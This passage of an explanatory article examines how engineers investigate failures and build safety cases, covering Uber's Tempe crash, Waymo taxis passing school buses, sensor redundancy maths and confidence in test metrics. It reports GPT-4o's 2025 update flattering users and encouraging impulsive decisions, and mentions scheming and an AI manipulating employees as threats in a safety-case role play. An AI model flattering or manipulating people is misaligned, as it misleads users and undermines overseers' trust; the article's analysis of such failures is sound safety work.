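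No one tested how quickly an attentive operator would have reacted. A police officer driving towards a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle could see her from 194 metres away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew she would be there. Investigators combined such observations with the car's stopping time and research on where drivers look in a bend. Their estimate of the time available is cautious because they seem to have subtracted the whole 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at constant speed.

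### An update that agreed with everyone

Investigations can also explain failures that build up over many conversations. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

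OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the results before release had looked good. The model did well on the company's standard sets of test questions. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the update.

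The A/B tests may have correctly shown that people enjoyed the new model. But the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, and OpenAI notes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A test that relies on users' approval is poorly suited to detecting that training has made a model too agreeable.

OpenAI's explanation became more detailed within a few days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a thread on OpenAI's forum). It promised to refine its training techniques and the standing instructions it gives the model. The software developer Simon Willison criticised this account as "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second and compared it to a good postmortem of a computer outage (Willison, 2025).

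In the second account, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including the new reward, the use of memory from earlier chats and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an "early assessment" and said that the changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

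The account does not report an experiment that isolated these changes. Withdrawing the update was a kind of intervention, and the return of more balanced answers is good evidence that the update as a whole was responsible. The three changes may have an effect only in combination, so to separate them OpenAI would have to retrain the model with every possible subset, eight versions in all, and compare their sycophancy. Without such a comparison, the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis, and a developer who dropped only the thumbs-up reward might find that the other changes still caused problems.

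### Driverless taxis and school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and remain stopped. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to investigate Waymo's driverless taxis for failing to do so. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a media report of a single incident prompted the investigation. A month later, NHTSA's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented.

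Waymo gave its explanation in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The older feature had apparently caused no such trouble until a change elsewhere in the software altered the predictions it received. A safety argument that covered only the changed part could easily have omitted this interaction.

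Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions. The update also included other improvements for school buses, so even a clear fall in violations afterwards would not have shown that Waymo had found the right cause.

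CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations in Austin by late January 2026, while Waymo said it had seen "material improvement". In one of the later incidents, on 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November repair concerned how the software weighed staying put against blocking the bus, so it could hardly have prevented the assistant's mistake.

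Waymo's explanation may not account for all the earlier incidents either. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, they had another cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The repair therefore did not stop cars from passing school buses, though it may have corrected the particular fault it was meant for. The rate of incidents could still have fallen. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 30 in the ten months after it, 60% came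 afterwards even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the lack of citations may also be because nobody recorded the violations or because schools were closed for the summer.

### Knowing how it ended

A single event can refute a general claim. The Tempe collision, for example, showed that Uber's car would not always avoid a pedestrian it had detected five seconds ahead. But one collision is very little evidence of how often the same sequence would occur, or of whether it revealed the car's most urgent weakness. Investigators also study only the failures that come to light, so they can miss a weakness that is just as dangerous but has so far produced only unnoticed near misses.

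Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI concluded that its testers' unease had been "hinting at something important". To decide how much weight to give that unease, the company would need to know how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they had been uneasy about four of the previous five such updates, their unease would have been of little use before the release.

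Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason, though the delay looks reckless after a death. Uber later told investigators that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. By then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph, so the effect of removing the delay at the original speeds is unknown.

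Investigators usually depend on the developer for data as well. Uber supplied the record of how its software had classified the woman. The NTSB could compare the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's equipment, but it had no second source for the classifications. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded violations independently of Waymo, so the district could show that the violations continued after the repair. Outsiders had no comparable way to check OpenAI's account. Users could see that the model had become sycophantic, but only the company could retrain it to find out why.

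## Combining the evidence in one safety argument

Unlike a failure investigation, a safety case is about failures that haven't happened yet. To make one, engineers combine measured failure rates with claims about causes. They may claim that a detector tested in one city will do as well in another, that retraining has fixed a weakness, or that the radar will catch what the camera misses, but a miss rate alone doesn't support any of these claims.

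### What would defeat each claim

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence that supports it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results carry over to new conditions | Experiments on which conditions affect the detector, and a trial in the new place | In the same condition, such as rain, the miss rate differs between the two places |
| A repair will work | Retraining experiments that isolate the suspected cause | The same failures return in use, or new ones appear |
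| Redundant channels fail independently | Analysis of what the channels share, and joint tests in difficult conditions | Both fail together more often than their separate rates predict |

A detector that misses 0.1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 1% in rain should miss 0.46% in a new city where 40% of encounters happen in rain, assuming the cities differ in no other way that affects the misses. The manufacturer can test this prediction in shadow operation, where 10,000 separate encounters should produce between about 33 and 59 misses. If there are 80, the assumption was wrong. If 6 of the 80 happened in dry weather, as predicted, the other 74 mean that the miss rate in rain is 1.85% instead of 1%. Perhaps the rain is heavier there, or more people carry umbrellas.

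Because the trial measures the new rate directly, it makes the causal claim nearly unnecessary for a rate of 0.46%. But if the requirement were one miss in 10,000 encounters, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss in every new city. Knowing which differences matter could save most of that work.

The claim that a repair will work often comes from the backward analysis that Burton describes. The best support for it is an experiment in which removing the suspected cause removes the failures. When Singh and colleagues corrected the way a hospital counted emergency visits, for example, their test no longer detected the drop in accuracy. Violations continued after Waymo's school-bus update, which would defeat such a claim, at least if the company expected the update to stop them all.

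Some repairs allow a stronger argument. Detectors often draw a box that doesn't quite cover the pedestrian. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), Cheng, Schuster and Burton add a cautious step after the detector has removed duplicate boxes. Such a step might enlarge every box by a fixed margin. They wrote an argument that their step was effective and translated it into statements for a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs. In doing so, they found that the argument lacked some of the claims it needed.

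A proof still applies only if its premises are true. If one premise is that no box is more than 20 centimetres out of place, engineers have to measure the errors and need a reason to expect the same limit to hold in fog. Enlarging boxes also does not protect a pedestrian who has no box.

### Two channels with something in common

Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that disables both at once. Reliability engineers call this share beta and use it in the beta-factor model:

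Shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

Separate causes: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

Both channels miss: 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

The car therefore overlooks about 5.1 pedestrians in 100,000, roughly 51 times as many as it would if the channels failed independently. This is a common-cause failure, in which two supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Even if engineers halved the misses that have separate causes in each channel, the joint rate would fall only from 5.09 to 5.02 in 100,000.

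Channels can also fail together when nothing disables both at once. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each channel misses 5.05% of pedestrians, and that each misses 0.05% in all other conditions. Each channel still misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if the misses are independent within fog and outside it, the joint rate is

0.99 × 0.0005² + 0.01 × 0.0505² ≈ 0.000026

or 26 in a million. Fog affects both channels, much as dense traffic does in the two-sensor network of Gansch and colleagues. Here the engineers have a good remedy if they know about the fog. If the car doesn't drive in it, the joint rate falls to one in four million.

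### BMW's factor of 100

BMW sells an automated driving system for motorway traffic jams that lets drivers take their eyes off the road at up to 60 km/h. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method behind its approval and explains how redundancy can reduce the data needed to validate such a system.

In its simplest example, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to each count, as in Herd and colleagues' method, the estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then

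p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If BMW tested only the complete car, it would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, instead of the 1,000 encounters, to reach the same estimate.

This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, because they use different physical principles. But suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves something that defeats two sensors at once, such as a pedestrian almost entirely hidden by a van. That alone would make the car fail about nine times as often as calculated. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters would include no such case and so would not reveal the problem. Checking directly that joint failures are as rare as calculated would take about 100,000 encounters, and redundancy was meant to make such a large test unnecessary. Most of the support for independence therefore has to come from knowing what could make the sensors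 fail together.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends recording the distance at which each sensor channel detects an obstacle accurately enough, instead of a pass or fail, because even a late detection can make a collision less severe. Within a few hundred encounters, these distances could also show whether the camera and the lidar tend to detect obstacles late on the same occasions. They would not reveal a rare cause that has no effect on either sensor until it disables both.

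The framework supplements different physical principles with other measures against shared causes of failure. In a later example, where the channels are only "(mostly) independent", the developers train each channel on a separate data set to make simultaneous failures less likely. In extreme weather, the car hands control to the driver or performs a safe manoeuvre by itself. Risk estimates may also be wrong when several probabilities depend on a common variable, so the framework recommends cautious estimates, narrower scenarios or a more detailed model. Its validation stage includes a separate analysis of dependent performance. The factor of 100 is therefore best read as an illustration of what independence would make possible, especially since the framework states that its example figures sacrifice some realism for clarity.

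Another of these examples shows how little dependence a design can tolerate. In a traffic jam, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car has to brake for it. This happens once every 50 hours, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the developers allow one death per billion hours from this scenario, the system may fail in at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

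of such encounters. Demonstrating this for the complete car would take about two million trials. With three equally good and independent channels, each could fail once in about 2,450 encounters, because 3 × (1 / 2,450)² is also about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A few thousand trials could support that. However, if as few as one in 800 of each channel's failures had a shared cause, those failures alone would use up the entire allowance.

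The three channels in the example could still fail from a shared cause. Each channel uses the car's speed to calculate a safe distance, so a speed reading that is too low could make all three leave too little room. An error in estimating the lane could likewise make several channels treat the stopped car as out of the way. The example neglects both errors for simplicity, although its lane estimate has redundant sources of its own. Training the networks on separate data may not prevent shared failures either. If the annotators of all three data sets followed a rule to ignore vehicles more than half hidden, the three networks could well have the same weakness.

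### Doubt about the measurements

All these calculations start from measured rates, which may themselves be wrong. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use a method called subjective logic to include this doubt in the argument. They turn a test result into an "opinion" with three parts that add up to 1. For r successes and s failures, these are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

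uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

They trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and examined its results for construction signs, which signal an automated car to hand control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The resulting opinion has a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004, and its 95% interval for the true recall is 95.6% to 99.1%.

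Herd and Burton then form a second opinion about how far to trust the first. They begin with the network's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its results, and arrive at a trust of 0.995. Multiplying the original belief and disbelief by this number reduces both slightly and adds the difference to the uncertainty, which rises to about 0.01. By the formula above, a test with only about 200 signs would give the same uncertainty. The interval now runs from 94% to 99.4%, and Herd and Burton recommend assuming a recall of at most 94% for safety purposes. The first interval would satisfy a safety case that required 95%, but the second would not.

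Gaps in the data have a larger effect. Herd and Burton list combinations of conditions, such as a wet street in the evening, and measure coverage as the share of these combinations that the data include. The lower end of the interval falls to 91% with 99% coverage and to 70% with 90% coverage.

These adjustments correct overconfidence in the 98%, but they don't explain why the network missed ten signs. The adjusted figure would be the same whether the signs were dirty, far away or partly hidden by a lorry, so it doesn't help an engineer decide what to repair.

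It can also be hard to tell how large the adjustment should be without knowing the causes. Suppose the people who assembled the test left out 20 construction signs because they couldn't make them out. If the network recognises these signs as often as the others, its recall remains 98%. But if mud makes them hard for both people and the network to recognise, and the network misses half of them, recall falls to 480 out of 500, or 96%. Mud then affects both the test and the network, just as fog affects both sensors. A discount based only on the number of missing signs would be the same in both cases.

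The discount for calibration is also debatable. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can lead to misclassifications and so bias recall, but a test at a fixed threshold already counts those misclassifications. They acknowledge that further empirical work is needed to establish how well their intervals represent the real statistical uncertainty.

They also describe an earlier method, by Goodenough and colleagues, that counts "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. If engineers have ruled out three of five defeaters, their confidence is 3/5. This doesn't mean the claim is 60% likely to be true, because the two remaining doubts may be much more serious than the other three.

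### Understanding as part of the decision

Even when a safety case contains all this evidence, the person who approves the product may not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that this is becoming more likely. Developers work under time pressure, and AI can generate documents that look coherent although nobody has understood them. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they understand four things:

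- the safety justification, meaning the claims, the argument and the evidence
- the system and the environment in which it will operate
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- why they are making this decision and not an alternative one

Experts first prepare an "Understanding Basis", which extends the usual safety case. It must show that the argument is consistent, that it rests on evidence, that it agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't, and that its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. For example, engineers might assume that two sensors fail independently. This is almost never exactly true, but it may be close enough if they can show that shared causes of failure are sufficiently rare.

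The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement". For each of the four subjects, decision-makers have to show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict the effect of a change, and challenge and revise it. Prediction depends most directly on causal knowledge. For example, a manager who approves a cheaper car without radar should be able to say which claims in the safety case no longer hold. Decision-makers may rely on specialists, but they have to justify doing so and record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. Suggested tests include defending the safety case without automated help and responding to a plausible but flawed AI-generated argument.

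Barrett and colleagues tried parts of this method in a role play. Over 12 weeks, a team of four, supported by a research leader and the method's developer, considered whether a fictional robot manufacturer should use an AI agent to write software. They started from a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model was incapable of causing severe harm through scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). That case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, so its conclusion did not carry over to another company.

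The team responded by changing the system and the decision. The fictional company would now decide whether to invest in better controls and more evidence, rather than whether to approve the agent for use. The team also compared its argument with official guidance on human insider threats and found that it had overlooked the possibility of an AI manipulating employees.

These results are useful, but the team designed the tests for decision-makers and didn't run them. The trial therefore doesn't show that the method can distinguish managers who understand a safety case from those who have learned to talk about it. No second team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case, so some of the improvements may have come from twelve weeks of careful thought rather than the method.

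### When the evidence disagrees

Suppose paired simulations show that rain raises a detector's miss rate by 3 percentage points, but in road recordings the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in both wet and dry weather. Averaging the two results and claiming an effect of 1.5 points would be a mistake, because both may be correct:

| | Near pedestrians missed | Distant pedestrians missed | Share of pedestrians who are distant | All missed |
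|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry recordings | 4% | 10% | 50% | 7% |
| Wet recordings | 7% | 13% | 0% | 7% |

In this example, rain raises the miss rate by 3 percentage points at either distance. The effect doesn't show in the recordings because in wet weather the test drivers kept to narrow streets, where every pedestrian was near. On a wide road in the rain, the detector would miss 13% of distant pedestrians. The recordings contain no distant pedestrians in rain, so engineers could estimate this figure only by adding the simulated effect to the dry-weather miss rate.

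Other explanations are possible, and each calls for a different check:

- There may be too few wet recordings. With 200 wet and 2,000 dry encounters and a miss rate of 7% in both, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to +3.7 points, which includes the simulated effect. More wet recordings would narrow it.
- The real rain may have been lighter. Engineers can repeat the simulation with the rainfall recorded on the road.
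- The simulated rain may look wrong. Photographs of the same streets in wet and dry weather would help to find out.
- The recordings may not include every pedestrian. If a lidar supplied the list of people present, it may have missed some of the same people in the rain. Human annotators can check a sample.

Until the engineers know which explanation is right, the safety case should normally use the less favourable result and allow for the extra 3 points. If the simulated rain is unrealistic, a repair that trains the detector on it may teach it to handle conditions that never occur on a road. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone detectors similarly improved only in simulated darkness. Engineers should therefore use real images to check whether a repair has worked. A faithful simulation can, however, give better evidence of whether darkness itself causes misses than recordings in which many other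 things vary.

Formulas for combining beliefs are risky when the evidence conflicts. Suppose one analyst is 99% sure that unrealistic rain explains the discrepancy, a second is 99% sure that distance does, and each gives the remaining 1% to faulty labels. Dempster's rule, a formula for merging beliefs from separate sources, discards every combination on which the analysts disagree and rescales the rest. Faulty labels are the only explanation that both analysts consider possible, so the rule assigns that explanation 100% belief. Herd and Burton mention the criticism that this rule can give counterintuitive results, and the reply that it works well for the kind of problem it was meant for. Cheng and colleagues also found limits to using such rules in safety arguments.

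Barrett and colleagues call a safety case "pathologically" coherent if it is coherent only because its writers ignored or suppressed something. One of their questions for reviewers is whether the case becomes coherent "only by narrowing the system boundary". For example, a manufacturer that can't explain the simulated effect of rain might remove rain from the operational design domain. This is a sensible precaution if the car can reliably recognise rain and end automated driving when the rain starts. If it can't, people will still cross in front of it in the rain, but the safety case will no longer cover them.
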